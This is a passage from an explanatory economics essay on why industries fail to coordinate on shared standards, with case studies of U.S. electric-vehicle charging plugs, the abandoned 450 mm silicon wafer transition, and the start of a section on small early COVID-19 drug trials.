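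Li (2019), in *Compatibility and Investment in the U.S. Electric Vehicle Market*, describes how the market split among three charging standards. Nissan developed the Chademo standard with Tokyo Electric Power and other Japanese carmakers, and began building American stations when it delivered the first Leaf in December 2010. Tesla announced its Supercharger network in September 2012, three months after the first Model S. A month later the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) published a third standard, Combo, now usually called CCS. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, Volkswagen, Daimler and BMW supported it, but by Li's account no car on the American market used it until BMW's i3 in May 2014. BMW announced its own stations two months later.

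The networks suited different cars. Tesla placed its stations 100 to 150 miles apart along the interstate highways, for cars with a range of about 200 miles. Nissan had over three times as many stations as either rival, mostly near cities, for cars with a range of about 80 miles.

### Why build chargers that rivals can't use?

At first there were probably too few electric cars for anyone to profit from selling electricity to their drivers. Carmakers built fast chargers to help sell cars, and often gave the electricity away. Tesla offered it free for the life of the car, and Nissan and BMW for the first two or three years. Zhao, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, estimates that coverage by Tesla's Supercharger network, either locally or along highways, is worth about as much to buyers as a 4 percent price cut.

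Suppose two carmakers earn 100 each, and either can build a charging network for 40. A network attracts new electric-car buyers, which adds 25 to the profit of each carmaker whose cars can use it. If the plugs differ, a carmaker with a network also takes 30 in profit from a rival that has none. A second network adds nothing if the plug is shared.

| | Separate plugs | Shared plug |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
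| Only firm 1 builds | 115, 70 | 85, 125 |
| Both build | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |

With separate plugs, each firm earns more by building a charging network, whether or not the other builds one, so they pay for two networks and earn 85 each. If they share a plug, each firm would rather use the other's network than pay for its own, so neither builds one and drivers have no fast chargers. The firms' combined earnings would be highest, at 210, with a single shared network, or 105 each if they split its cost.

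In this example, carmakers therefore build too many chargers when their plugs differ and too few when they share one. Real carmakers may gain enough from their own customers to build chargers even when rivals can use them. Estimating how much a shared plug would reduce building requires data.

### Estimating the effect of a single plug

Li studied the first five years of the American plug-in car market, 2011 to 2015, when annual sales in metropolitan areas grew from about 14,000 to 140,000. The data cover quarterly new registrations of each model in 365 metropolitan areas, and the opening dates, locations and charging standards of stations.

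A city may have both many chargers and many electric cars simply because carmakers build chargers where they expect to sell cars. Li needed changes in prices and chargers that were unrelated to local demand, and found them in government subsidies. State subsidies for buyers ranged from $250 to $7,500, and legislatures changed them at different times. Some states also paid 10 to 50 percent of the cost of a charging station. A federal stimulus program built stations in cities that officials had picked before the cars went on sale, so the quarter in which a station opened depended largely on permits and construction delays. Any rise in sales after such an opening was therefore probably due to the new station.

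Li also controlled for permanent differences between cities and for national trends. These controls don't remove every source of bias, since a state might raise its subsidies because local interest in electric cars was growing. Li estimates that a 1 percent price cut raises a model's sales by about 2.7 percent, and that doubling the number of fast chargers in a city raises sales of battery-only cars there by roughly 4 to 5 percent.

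Li then simulated the same five years with a single plug, keeping car prices and battery ranges fixed. In the first version, the chargers stayed where they were, but every car could use all of them. Total plug-in sales rose about 5 percent. Tesla's sales rose 49 percent, because its cars could easily travel between everyone else's stations. Sales of Combo cars rose 16 percent, and those of Chademo cars fell slightly.

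In the second version, carmakers build the same number of stations but can choose new sites. They had tended to build in the same profitable cities when their plugs differed. A shared plug makes a second station in the same city less valuable, so they spread out, and the number of metropolitan areas with at least one station rises from 179 to 339.

In the final version, Nissan, BMW and Tesla also choose how many stations to build, each responding to the others until none would gain by changing its plans. The table compares the results with those of a planner who builds whatever is best for consumers and carmakers together.

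| | Three plugs | One plug, carmakers build | One plug, planner builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charging locations | 1,869 | 1,816 | 1,538 |
| Plug-in cars sold | 488,000 | 590,000 | 573,000 |
| Carmakers' profits on the cars | $6.3 billion | $8.1 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Consumers' gain over three plugs | | $0.5 billion | $3.1 billion |

With a single plug and privately built chargers, car sales are 20.8 percent higher and there are 2.8 percent fewer charging locations. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, rises by $490 million.

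On these figures, a shared plug would have done little to discourage building. Nissan builds 52 fewer stations, and BMW and Tesla don't cut back at all. Even the planner builds fewer stations than the carmakers do. Li suggests this is because cars still differ in range, so a carmaker can put its stations where they mainly help its own customers. But Li capped each company at the number of stations it had actually built. BMW and Tesla are at their caps both with and without a shared plug, so the simulation can't show whether they would have built more.

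The estimate of consumers' gain is very uncertain. Its standard error is $1.1 billion, more than twice the estimate, so the data are also consistent with a loss. The estimate of carmakers' gain, $1.9 billion, is much more precise, but it assumes that they wouldn't change their prices.

The estimated 20.8 percent rise in sales also calls for some caution. Two-thirds of the extra cars use the Combo standard. Sales of Combo cars jump from about 16,000 to 84,000, but rise by only 16 percent when the stations stay in place. The simulation also starts from 488,000 sales with three plugs, whereas the real total was about 417,000. It seems safer to conclude only that a shared plug would have increased sales.

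These are the 2019 estimates. In an earlier version, *Compatibility and investment in the U.S. electric vehicle market* (2017), Li emphasized that requiring compatibility could either help or harm. The latest version, from August 2023, is under revision for the *American Economic Review*, so the numbers may not be final.

### Who would have lost?

In the simulation, Nissan loses $196 million under a single plug because it had the most stations and drivers of other companies' cars can now use them. BMW gains $669 million and Tesla $1.26 billion. Having three plugs was therefore not a coordination failure in the strict sense, since one of the main companies preferred it. The others could have paid Nissan several times its loss, but they would have had to agree on the amount and on which plug to use. Li thinks losses like Nissan's may explain why the industry hadn't standardized on its own.

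Tesla got part of the benefit without sharing its own stations. In March 2015 it released an adapter in the United States that let its cars use Chademo chargers, while Nissan's cars still couldn't use Tesla's. It first took orders at $1,000 and soon cut the price to $450. In Li's model, the average benefit to a Tesla buyer is $426. The lower price is close to that, which gives the estimate some support, though a price needn't equal the average buyer's benefit.

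### Four routes to compatibility

Farrell and Simcoe describe four ways for an industry to make its products compatible. Companies can fight a standards war, negotiate in a committee, follow a choice that somebody powerful imposes, or use converters.

In a standards war, the backers of each technology compete for early users, hoping everyone else will follow. They have good reason to hurry, so the war may be short. But customers may wait to see who wins. When backers of a rival disc format called DIVX announced their plans, adoption of the DVD slowed for a time. People who choose the losing side can end up with equipment that nobody supports, and the winner may control a closed system. A war can also show that a single standard wasn't needed. Bluetooth's designers meant it for home networks, but people used Wi-Fi for that and Bluetooth for headsets and keyboards.

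Committees compare the technologies directly and usually include engineers who care about quality, so they may choose better. They are also slow, especially when members can block a decision. Farrell and Saloner modelled committees and standards wars, and found that committees reach a common standard more often but take longer. Combining the two can work better than either alone, because a firm tired of waiting can move first in the market while talks continue.

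*The grand coalition versus competing coalitions* (Van Wegberg, 2003) argues that some of the delay is deliberate. Delegates whose companies have something to lose can drag out the talks. Smaller, competing groups work faster but may choose incompatible standards. Even a committee that includes everyone can't guarantee compatibility, because members may sell products during the talks to strengthen their position. Nissan had been selling the Leaf for almost two years when SAE published Combo.

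A government, a large customer or the company that leads the market can end such a deadlock. A market leader that expects much of the benefit may be willing to pay much of the cost, but it may equally choose whatever keeps competitors out. Governments may lack the technical knowledge to choose well, or may listen too much to one company, and the industry can then get stuck with their choice.

Converters also avoid the deadlock, but a company can use them to its own advantage. Atari built one to let its customers play games made for Nintendo's console, but Nintendo blocked it by asserting its intellectual property rights in an encryption chip. Tesla succeeded with a similarly one-sided adapter.

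### Why some markets never settle

Many markets keep several standards, even though network effects should push them toward one. Simcoe and Watson (2019) explain this in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* with a model of two firms. Each firm gains *b* from using its own technology and *c* from using the same technology as the other firm.

Suppose each firm gains 2 from using its own technology (*b*) and 4 from matching the other firm (*c*). If they agree on firm 1's technology, firm 1 gets 6 and firm 2 gets 4. If each uses its own, they get 2 each. Game theorists call this game the battle of the sexes. If neither firm knows which of them will adopt the other's technology, there is an equilibrium in which each picks its own 75 percent of the time. They then match only 37.5 percent of the time and earn an average of 3 each, less than the 4 a firm gets by agreeing to use the other's technology.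 Simcoe and Watson call this failure to match fragmentation. If *b* rises to 3, the firms match only 22 percent of the time.

Contests between rival standards often end in a deal. In the contest over 56-kilobit modems, US Robotics led the market but quickly accepted a new common standard. The standard included much of the company's own intellectual property, and the company had depended on a rival's technology in the previous generation of modems. Its early lead was useful mainly for bargaining.

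Agreement is harder when one firm doesn't want compatibility. For that firm *c* is negative, usually because it would lose customers to a smaller competitor. In the late 1990s AOL had the largest instant-messaging service and repeatedly blocked rivals that tried to connect to its users. Simcoe and Watson call this a contested fork, and it continues until something changes the payoffs. AOL's payoffs changed when the US communications regulator attached a condition to its merger with Time Warner, and changed again when text messages and social networks began to compete with it.

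Their third category, splintering, covers many separate users who each choose what suits them locally, as the early American railways did with track gauge.

American charging had elements of both fragmentation and a fork. Most carmakers stood to gain from a common plug but had committed to different ones, and an industry meeting could have helped with that problem. If Li's estimates are right, Nissan was better off without a common plug, which a meeting could not have helped with.

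### How Tesla's plug became the standard

Tesla opened its plug design to other companies in late 2022 and named it the North American Charging Standard (NACS), according to the Joint Office of Energy and Transportation's *Joint Office Supports Charging Standardization to Enhance EV Charging Experience* (2023). Teslarati, a news site that follows Tesla, reports that only Aptera, a small startup, adopted it early. Ford and General Motors had already committed to CCS and showed little interest.

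Other carmakers changed their minds when Tesla also offered access to its Superchargers. Ford and General Motors both pledged in 2023 to make their future North American cars compatible with Tesla's technology, as St. John describes in *Tesla has pulled ahead on EV charging. Now, the hard part begins*. Tesla's plug already had the largest installed base. ABI Research's *An End to the Plug Wars* puts Tesla's share of American battery-car sales over the previous five years at 72 percent. Charging companies soon announced that they would add the plug, including Electrify America, a Volkswagen subsidiary with a large network. The ICCT, a research group on clean transport, reports that most of the remaining big carmakers made similar commitments, with Stellantis as the main exception.

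These carmakers made their decisions publicly and one after another, which can avoid the coordination failure that may arise when companies choose at the same time without knowing what the others will do. Each company that joined made it harder for the rest to sell cars without access to Tesla's stations.

Carmakers that adopted Tesla's plug would also depend on a direct competitor. SAE reduced that risk by turning the plug into an independent standard, J3400, and published a first technical report in December 2023. The White House backed the change the same month (Fortune, 2023). Farrell and Simcoe note that market leaders sometimes hand a technology to a standards body to show that they won't exploit those who adopt it, as Xerox did with Ethernet. SAE did not publish its earlier Combo standard until late 2012, when two rivals were already on the market. With J3400, it only had to confirm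 a choice that most of the industry had already made.

### Cars have moved faster than chargers

Hyundai's 2025 Ioniq 5 was the first non-Tesla car with Tesla's port built in. Atlas EV Hub reports that at least eight other carmakers have followed, and that Stellantis, the last to join, plans to introduce the port on the 2027 Dodge Charger. More than 35 models with the port should be available in the US by the end of 2026, according to Electrek's *EVgo bets on NACS as Tesla’s charging port takes over US EVs* (2026).

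The chargers are changing more slowly. The United States had 77,776 public fast-charging ports in mid-2026, according to EVwire, and Tesla owned almost 37,000 of them. On other networks, 75 percent of ports were CCS and only 5 percent were NACS at the end of 2025, according to The Truth About Cars' *EV Fast-Charging Ports Grow by 30,000 as EV Sales Fall Off*. These figures suggest that about half of all ports have Tesla's plug, nearly all of them on Tesla's own network.

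New stations haven't switched to NACS either. In the second quarter of 2026, CCS accounted for 70.8 percent of new ports outside Tesla's network and NACS for 22.9 percent, and operators mostly installed NACS alongside CCS. That is reasonable, because most non-Tesla cars already sold still need CCS. Mobility Engineering's *DC Fast-Charging Adapters Are a Transition Strategy, Not a Stopgap* (2026) expects the two plugs to coexist for several more years. Unlike the coexistence of the Internet's two protocols, this should end as old cars wear out, since carmakers have little reason to keep selling cars with the old port.

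Companies have kept building chargers during the move to a common plug. They added a record of more than 18,000 fast ports in 2025, according to Axios' *Surge in public charging infrastructure defies EV slowdown* (2026). This isn't a clean test of the trade-off in the earlier example, because compatibility weakens the reason to build chargers only when a company uses them to sell its own cars. Many of the builders are now charging companies and retailers such as Walmart, which don't make cars and get more customers when a plug fits more cars.

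Tesla is in both positions, and a shared plug doesn't oblige it to share every station. CharIN's *The shift to NACS* says that most, but not all, of Tesla's ports are open to other cars. Tesla can also sell electricity to the drivers of those cars to recover some of what it spends on stations that help its competitors.

### Europe and China

Other governments acted earlier. *Strategies for Setting a National Electric Vehicle Charger Standard* (2023), an ICCT working paper, compares the paths that China, Europe, Japan and the United States took. China's government set its own national standard, GB/T. In Japan, Chademo became dominant without competition from a network like Tesla's. The European Union adopted a directive in 2014 that favored a European version of Combo.

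The European rule requires stations built after 2018 to work with the chosen standard but lets them offer others as well. A company that believes in a different plug can still try it by fitting a second cable, and drivers with the common plug can use any new station.

Europe may have chosen the worse plug in CCS. Matt Teske, head of the charging-software company Chargeway, told reporters that Tesla's is objectively superior. But nobody seems to have measured how much the difference matters to drivers, and it would have to matter a lot to outweigh years of incompatible stations. As with keyboards, it is easy to exaggerate the harm of settling on a slightly inferior design.

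### Waste or useful search?

The duplicated stations themselves cost little. Li estimates that a fast charger costs about $143,000, so the 331 that the planner leaves out would have cost about $47 million. If there was a large loss, it came from cars that people didn't buy and trips they couldn't make because the nearest charger had the wrong plug.

In 2012 nobody knew whether drivers would prefer short-range cars with chargers around town or long-range cars with chargers along the highway, so it was useful to have Nissan test one and Tesla the other. But they could have done so with the same plug. Farrell and Simcoe cite an argument for prolonging a standards war when settling on the wrong technology would be very costly, because people learn more in the meantime. That argument is weak here because the choice of plug mattered much less than where companies put the chargers.

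A better defense is that Tesla might not have built its network if competitors could have used it from the start. Li's simulation can't rule this out, because it assumes that all three companies are in the business of building chargers. Public money might have replaced the private incentive. Chattopadhyaya, in *Competition for a New Automobile Technology and Impact of Station Build-out*, simulated a large federal charging program starting in 2010 and found that people would have adopted electric cars sooner, with more models to choose from and less market power for Tesla. Canary Media's *Will universally compatible EV chargers ever be a reality in the US?* explains that the real program, with $5 billion for chargers, came only with a law passed in 2021.

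Keeping Tesla's stations exclusive did little harm to other drivers at first, because a car with an 80-mile range couldn't have crossed the gaps between stations. That changed from 2017, when other companies began selling cars with much longer ranges, but Tesla didn't open its plug for another five years. Those five years are the most likely to have been wasteful, but Li's data end in 2015.

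## 450 mm silicon wafers: an investment no company would make alone

Chipmakers that wanted larger silicon wafers couldn't build everything they needed themselves, as carmakers could with fast chargers. A chip plant uses hundreds of machines from many suppliers, and the machines must all handle the same wafer size. In 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to work toward 450 mm wafers. Suppliers built dozens of prototype machines, but the project closed at the end of 2016 without a production line.

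A wafer is a thin disc of very pure silicon. Chipmakers build many chips on it at once by adding layers, printing patterns and etching material away, then cut it into individual chips. Many machines process the whole wafer at once, so a larger wafer yields more chips for little extra work. In *Understanding the Effects of Larger Wafers*, an MIT thesis, George (2009) counts eight major changes in wafer size since the invention of the transistor. The largest wafers in production are 300 mm (12 inches) across. A 450 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area but would hold about 2.3 times as many chips, because a smaller share of it is wasted at the edge.

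The figure for the hoped-for saving came from ISMI, the research arm of a consortium of chipmakers. The last column of the table shows each rise in cost divided by 2.3.

| Type of cost | Share of cost at 300 mm | Cost per 450 mm wafer, compared with 300 mm | Change in cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 50% | 1.3 times | −43% |
| Utilities and maintenance | 19% | 1.3 times | −43% |
| Labor and other materials | 24% | 1.3 times | −43% |
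| Blank wafer | 7% | 5.5 times | +139% |
| Total | 100% | 1.6 times | −31% |

The first row also shows why toolmakers disliked the idea. To make the same number of chips, chipmakers would buy fewer than half as many machines at 1.3 times the price, so toolmakers' sales would fall by the same 43 percent that chipmakers would save. In *What Happened To 450mm?*, LaPedus, Sperling and Derbyshire quote Dave Hemker, the chief technology officer of the toolmaker Lam Research, complaining of "investing a whole bunch of money to cut my market size in half". Hemker added that this would be fine if Lam could charge twice as much, but at twice the price, chipmakers' total saving would shrink from 31 percent to about 15 percent.

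### Who paid for 300 mm

Intel had largely paid for the change to 150 mm wafers and IBM for the change to 200 mm, but toolmakers paid for most of the change to 300 mm, according to Solid State Technology's *450mm by 2012*. George cites estimates that the 300 mm machines cost $11.6 billion to develop, compared with $1.3 billion for the 200 mm ones.

Much of that money paid for doing the same work twice. In 1995 the industry agreed to start 300 mm production in 1998. The groups managing the change told toolmakers to design their first machines for an older generation of chips, while 200 mm machines were moving to the newest one. Lithography machines, which print the patterns, weren't ready in time, so nobody could assemble a complete production line. Then the Asian financial crisis of 1997 made chipmakers stop investing. By the time they resumed, the machines were out of date and toolmakers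 had to redesign them. Some toolmakers had guessed this would happen and saved money by starting late.

Sales were disappointing too. Singer, the editor of Solid State Technology, reported a 2008 talk in which Dan Hutcheson, an analyst of the equipment industry, said that toolmakers had shipped 800 to 1,200 lithography machines a year in the late 1990s but only about 500 a year after the change to 300 mm. A supplier of blank wafers later estimated that toolmakers had needed 20 years to recover their investment in 300 mm. McLellan (2014), in *The State of 450mm Wafers. And Intel Gossip*, reported this estimate only as dinner-table talk, but it suggests how people in the industry remembered the change.

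### From the 2008 agreement to the end of 2016

In May 2008, Intel, Samsung and TSMC announced that they aimed to have a 450 mm pilot line ready in 2012. Their press release, *Intel, Samsung, TSMC Reach Agreement for 450mm Wafer Manufacturing Transition* (2008), promised shared standards and a common timeline but mentioned no sum of money. Hutcheson joked that a press release was a lot cheaper than a $5 billion check. In *450mm Wafers*, Castellano (2010) observed that all three wanted the new size but "none of them wants to pay for it".

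Funding came in September 2011, when New York's governor announced $4.4 billion of investment by Intel, IBM, Samsung, TSMC and GlobalFoundries. The investment covered two projects, only one of which concerned 450 mm wafers, according to the governor's statement, reproduced in Griffiss Business Park's *SUNYIT part of $4.4 billion nanotechnology announcement* (2011). IBM had committed $3.6 billion to the other project, which was for new generations of chips, according to domain-b's *Firms line up $4.4 billion investment in New York* (2011). That leaves about $0.8 billion for 450 mm. The state added $400 million for the college in Albany that would house the work.

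The five companies and the college formed the Global 450 Consortium. Fudzilla's *ASML pulls plug on new generation of computer chips* puts its budget at $825 million over five years, with slightly more than half coming from toolmakers. Fudzilla is a minor technology site, but its total is consistent with the governor's figures. The industry's estimates of the full development cost started at $25 billion, so the consortium's budget would cover about 3 percent at most.

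Intel went further than the other chipmakers. In July 2012 it promised €553 million toward ASML's 450 mm work and bought about 10 percent of the company, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, for another €1.7 billion, as Silicon Semiconductor reported.

The engineering went fairly well. In a briefing, the consortium said it expected more than 25 machines to arrive in 2013 (G450C, 2013). It also reported that defects had dropped from over 3,000 per wafer in 2010 to about 30, even though the later count included much smaller defects. By the end of 2013 the consortium had 41 machines in Albany or at its partners and suppliers, and it expected volume production in 2018 or 2019.

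Then the buyers withdrew. In January 2014 Intel put a new plant in Arizona, Fab 42, on hold. Later that year Semiconductor Engineering reported that Samsung had backed away completely and that TSMC was lukewarm. William Holt, who ran manufacturing at Intel, said of 450 mm, "We can't do it alone." ASML paused its program until customers were clear about what they wanted and when. According to Silicon Semiconductor, ASML planned to use much of what it had learned in other machines. Nikon still delivered a lithography machine to Albany. *No Sign of 450mm on the Horizon* (McGrath, 2017) reports that the consortium ended its work at the end of 2016 and that its members declined an optional second phase.

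### Why waiting was safer

Suppose 450 mm wafers would save chipmakers 30 in total. Toolmakers must first spend 10 on development, and chipmakers must spend 5 on preparing plants. If both invest, chipmakers pay enough for the new machines that toolmakers end up 12 better off, before development costs, than if they had kept selling 300 mm machines. The table shows gains and losses compared with staying at 300 mm, with the chipmakers' result first.

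| | Toolmakers develop | Toolmakers wait |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers prepare | 13, 2 | −5, 0 |
| Chipmakers wait | 0, −10 | 0, 0 |

There are two equilibria, one in which both sides go ahead and one in which both wait, and both sides prefer the first. But toolmakers risk 10 to gain 2, so they should develop the machines only if they are more than 83 percent sure that chipmakers will buy them. Chipmakers risk 5 to gain 13 and need to be only 28 percent sure. Waiting is risk-dominant, mainly because toolmakers have so much to lose.

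Toolmakers also have to worry about the price. Once they have spent the 10, they would rather accept a premium of 6 than sell nothing, and chipmakers know this. If toolmakers expect to get less than 10, they won't develop the machines even if they are sure of finding buyers. Having few buyers makes this worse. Silicon Semiconductor reported that Kirk Hasserjian, a vice president at Applied Materials, thought only five or six companies might ever process 450 mm wafers. The wafer supplier at McLellan's table had canceled a 450 mm program partly for this reason. The price of a blank 300 mm wafer had fallen from $280 to between $60 and $70 in three years, and customers expected to pay no more per square inch for the larger size.

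Paying toolmakers in advance would help with both problems. If chipmakers contributed 8 to the development costs and paid a premium of only 4 later, the final gains would still be 13 and 2. But each side would need to be just 50 percent sure that the other would invest, and toolmakers would have less money at stake when they negotiated the price. Intel's payment to ASML worked roughly like this, but it covered only one type of machine.

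Hemker said that some of the toolmakers' big customers, the makers of memory chips, were telling them they would never move to 450 mm. He called this "almost the deal breaker". If memory plants stayed at 300 mm, toolmakers would have to develop each new generation of machines twice, once for those plants and once for Intel and TSMC at 450 mm.

George describes the toolmakers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which they would all do better if none developed the machines, but each is tempted to develop them to win its rivals' customers. This describes companies that make the same kind of machine well, but companies that make different kinds depend on each other, because an etching machine is useless in a plant with no lithography. Toolmakers therefore had reason to keep up with their direct rivals but also to wait for everyone else, which may be why companies that opposed 450 mm in public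 still built prototypes. Lam limited its risk by starting with improvements it could also use in its 300 mm machines.

The game above assumes that toolmakers gain if everyone moves, which may be too optimistic. In the two scenarios that George considered most realistic, they lose $15 billion and $20 billion as a group. Development accounts for less than $3 billion of each loss, and the rest is lost sales. These estimates are probably too high, because George counts lost revenue without subtracting the cost of building the unsold machines. George still recommended going ahead because the change would drive out weaker companies and leave the survivors healthier, but a toolmaker could hardly be sure of being one of the survivors.

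### Nobody wants to be ready first

Uncertainty about timing can stop a change that would benefit every firm. In *Adoption of standards under uncertainty*, Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2005) study firms that each choose a target date for adopting a new standard but finish later than planned by a random amount. A firm that is ready loses *c* per year until all the others are ready, and gains *d* per year after that. Without random delays, the firms could all choose the same day and none would have to wait.

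With delays, a firm has to consider the effect of aiming for one day earlier. If it finishes last, everyone starts a day sooner and it gains a day's worth of *d*; otherwise it waits a day longer and loses a day's worth of *c*. When its chance of being last is *q*, the expected gain and loss are equal if *q* × *d* = (1 − *q*) × *c*, which gives *q* = *c*/(*c* + *d*). Ostrovsky and Schwarz call this fraction the firm's support ratio. A firm whose chance of being last is below its support ratio will choose a later date.

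Only one firm can be last, so the firms' actual chances of being last add up to 1. If their support ratios add up to more than 1, at least one firm will want to postpone, whatever dates they choose, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to adopt the standard. If the ratios add up to less than 1 and the firms are patient enough, there is also an equilibrium in which they all adopt it.

Suppose five firms are all essential, waiting costs each of them 1 a year, and the new standard then earns each of them 3 a year. Each support ratio is 1/4 and the total is 1.25, so the standard fails even though all five firms want it. Shortening the delays doesn't help, because the result is the same for any amount of uncertainty. Adding essential firms makes adoption harder, because with *n* identical firms, the yearly benefit to each has to be more than *n* − 1 times its yearly cost of waiting.

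This seems to contradict Farrell and Saloner's finding that firms which all want a new standard will follow one another to it, but the result depends on how fast they can follow. If firms can adopt almost as soon as they see others adopt, Ostrovsky and Schwarz get the same result as Farrell and Saloner. If adoption takes years, a firm can't wait to see who is ready before it starts.

Ostrovsky and Schwarz don't discuss wafers, but chipmaking machines take years to develop, and a plant needs a complete set. A toolmaker that finishes early pays interest on its investment and may have to redesign its machines when chip technology moves on, as happened with 300 mm. *CMP's Transition to 450mm Manufacturing* (Borst, 2013) quotes Steve Johnson of Intel as saying in 2013 that the benefits of 450 mm required "flawless and synchronized execution across the industry". Their model probably exaggerates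 the problem, since most types of machine had several makers, so one late supplier needn't have held up everyone. No one has published the costs and benefits that would show whether the support ratios added up to more than 1.

### What a consortium can fix

Ostrovsky and Schwarz suggest several remedies. Firms can sign contracts that penalize lateness, if a court can tell who was late. They can merge, because a merged firm has one support ratio instead of two. If the five firms above became three, the total would drop from 1.25 to 0.75 and the standard would become workable. They can also develop the standard together, so that each can see the others' progress.

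Members and suppliers of the Albany consortium shared test wafers, a clean room and trial results, which made it cheaper to be early and easier to notice who was falling behind. Paul Farrar, who ran the consortium, expected no fundamental technical obstacles, but Semiconductor Digest also quotes him as saying, "if this isn't cheaper, no one is going to do it."

However, the consortium didn't commit anyone to buying the machines. The southern railways' cartel had bound its members to a date, whereas the companies in Albany could leave whenever their plans changed. In 2008, Hutcheson had proposed a stronger arrangement, in which several chipmakers would each pay a share, such as 20 percent, of a first 450 mm plant and divide its output. Hutcheson thought this could keep the total development cost between $5 billion and $10 billion. The plan would also have given toolmakers a customer before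 they had spent most of their money. Nobody built such a plant, perhaps because the chipmakers weren't convinced that they wanted one.

### Was 30 percent realistic?

The main challenge to the estimated saving came from SEMI, the toolmakers' trade association. Ellis (2010), one of its vice presidents, argued that some machines scan a wafer bit by bit and would need much longer for a larger one, so on average they would produce only 1.24 times as many chips from 450 mm wafers, rather than 2.3 times. If such machines made up 40 percent of equipment spending and the other figures in ISMI's estimate stayed the same, the total saving would be about 21 percent instead of 31.

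SEMI's members had an interest in a low estimate, just as ISMI's had in a high one. Similar warnings had also proved wrong before. Engineers had expected lithography machines to slow from 100 wafers an hour to 50 or 60 when wafers grew to 300 mm, but by 2008 the machines were processing 150. Hutcheson still had little faith in the 30 percent figure. He said analysts reached it because they had started with it, as they had for the two previous wafer sizes, though he added that the industry had historically achieved that figure.

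Hutcheson thought nobody could forecast the return, because a plant has 500 machines and an analyst might get each one's costs wrong by 10 percent. This argument isn't convincing as it stands, since independent errors would mostly cancel out, unlike errors that affect every machine, such as a wrong guess about demand for chips.

Even a saving of 30 percent applies only to the cost of processing wafers. Ellis put that at about 15 percent of the price of an advanced processor, so the finished product would become less than 5 percent cheaper. (Ellis also suggests a saving of perhaps 8 percent of overall costs. The two figures don't fit together, because 8 percent would require wafer processing to become more than 50 percent cheaper.)

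Intel and Samsung sold about $50 billion worth of chips in 2009, by Castellano's figures. If all production moved to the new size on the first day, saving 5 percent of that would be worth $2.5 billion a year and repay $25 billion in ten years, or about 14 years at 5 percent interest. Growing sales and TSMC's share would shorten this time. But in reality the companies would have had to build new plants at more than $10 billion each. SEMI's analysts calculated that a return of 15 to 20 percent would require building four to eight 450 mm plants a year for at least 15 years.

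By 2014 that looked very unlikely. Semiconductor Engineering reported that chipmakers were already struggling to fill their 300 mm plants in slow periods. The saving was probably real, but it depended on growth the companies could no longer count on.

### TSMC's calculation

TSMC had another reason to stay with 300 mm, according to a SemiWiki article based on the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022). Chiang was head of research at TSMC, which makes chips that other companies design. He said larger wafers serve less to raise productivity than to help big companies squeeze out small ones. When the size changes, toolmakers put their newest technology only into machines for the larger wafers. Smaller chipmakers can't afford those machines or use so much capacity, so they fall behind.

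This had worked in TSMC's favor at 300 mm, when its competitors were smaller. By 2013 its main competitors, Intel and Samsung, were both bigger. Around March of that year, Chiang advised the chief executive, Morris Chang, to stop promoting 450 mm. TSMC had 6,000 research engineers, and Chiang guessed that Intel had 8,000. If the new size occupied 3,000 engineers at each company, TSMC would have 3,000 left to compete with Intel's 5,000, or 60 percent as many instead of 75 percent.

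Chang held at least ten meetings on the move to 450 mm wafers and sent Chiang to consult toolmakers, who opposed it. In July 2013 ASML brought the three chipmakers together in a private room at a trade show in San Francisco. Holt urged everyone to share the cost and move quickly. Chiang replied that TSMC's priority was advanced technology, and Holt walked out. Samsung's representatives said nothing during the meeting.

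This is Chiang's recollection from nine years later, and it gives Chiang's own advice a decisive role. Chiang also wrongly says that nobody talked about 450 mm after the meeting, when the consortium was still claiming "full industry momentum" two months later. But the account fits Samsung's withdrawal and Holt's remark that Intel couldn't do it alone. According to SemiWiki, the reported reasons for Intel's retreat also included its underused plants and the empty Fab 42.

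If Chiang was right, TSMC expected to lose ground even if the whole industry successfully moved to 450 mm wafers. Many toolmakers expected to lose too, and memory makers saw no benefit. Because the companies didn't all want the change, this was probably not a coordination failure in the strict sense. Chipmakers might still have gained enough to compensate the others, but the estimates are too uncertain to show that.

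### Wafer size in 2026

The industry is still expanding with 300 mm wafers, which already made up 63.6 percent of chipmaking capacity at the end of 2016, according to IC Insights' *IC Makers Maximize 300mm, 200mm Wafer Capacity* (2017). In July 2026 the Chinese wafer maker Xi'an Eswin said it was making and selling more than a million 300 mm wafers a month, and it is aiming for a capacity of 1.8 million, according to DIGITIMES's *China's Xi'an Eswin tops 1 million monthly 12-inch wafer sales and output* (2026). Wafer shipments across all sizes rose 13.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, to 3,756 million square inches, equal to about 34 million 300 mm wafers, according to Evertiq's *Silicon wafer shipments increase 13.4% in Q3 as AI demand broadens* (2026).

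Weak demand is therefore no longer a strong argument against a larger wafer. But every new 300 mm plant adds to the installed base that chipmakers would have to replace, and toolmakers would still want to know who would buy the machines.

*Micron's 10-year deal with GlobalWafers signals tighter 12-inch supply* (Chen, 2026) reports that Micron, a memory maker, has signed a ten-year supply agreement with GlobalWafers and is providing $500 million in support. Toolmakers wanted a similar commitment from buyers for 450 mm wafers. Such a commitment is much easier to get for 300 mm wafers, because Micron already knows how to use them and GlobalWafers could sell them to someone else.

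## COVID-19 drug trials: many small studies and few answers

Doctors facing COVID-19 in early 2020 started trials without waiting for others, registering about eight a day in March and 17 a day in early April. They tested treatments ranging from malaria drugs to traditional Chinese medicine. Most of these trials were too small to show whether a treatment saved lives, and a handful of large ones produced most of the early answers that hospitals could rely on.

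### About 100 patients each

*Analysis of clinical and methodological characteristics of early COVID-19 treatment clinical trials* (Mainoli, Machado and colleagues, 2021) examined 580 treatment trials registered by April 19, 2020. The median planned enrollment was 100 patients, and a quarter of the trials had a target of 50 or fewer. *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic* (Janiaud, Axfors and colleagues, 2020) found the same median among 602 treatment trials from the pandemic's first 100 days. *Transparency and reporting characteristics of COVID-19 randomized controlled trials* later found a median size of 101 among 251 trials that had reported results.

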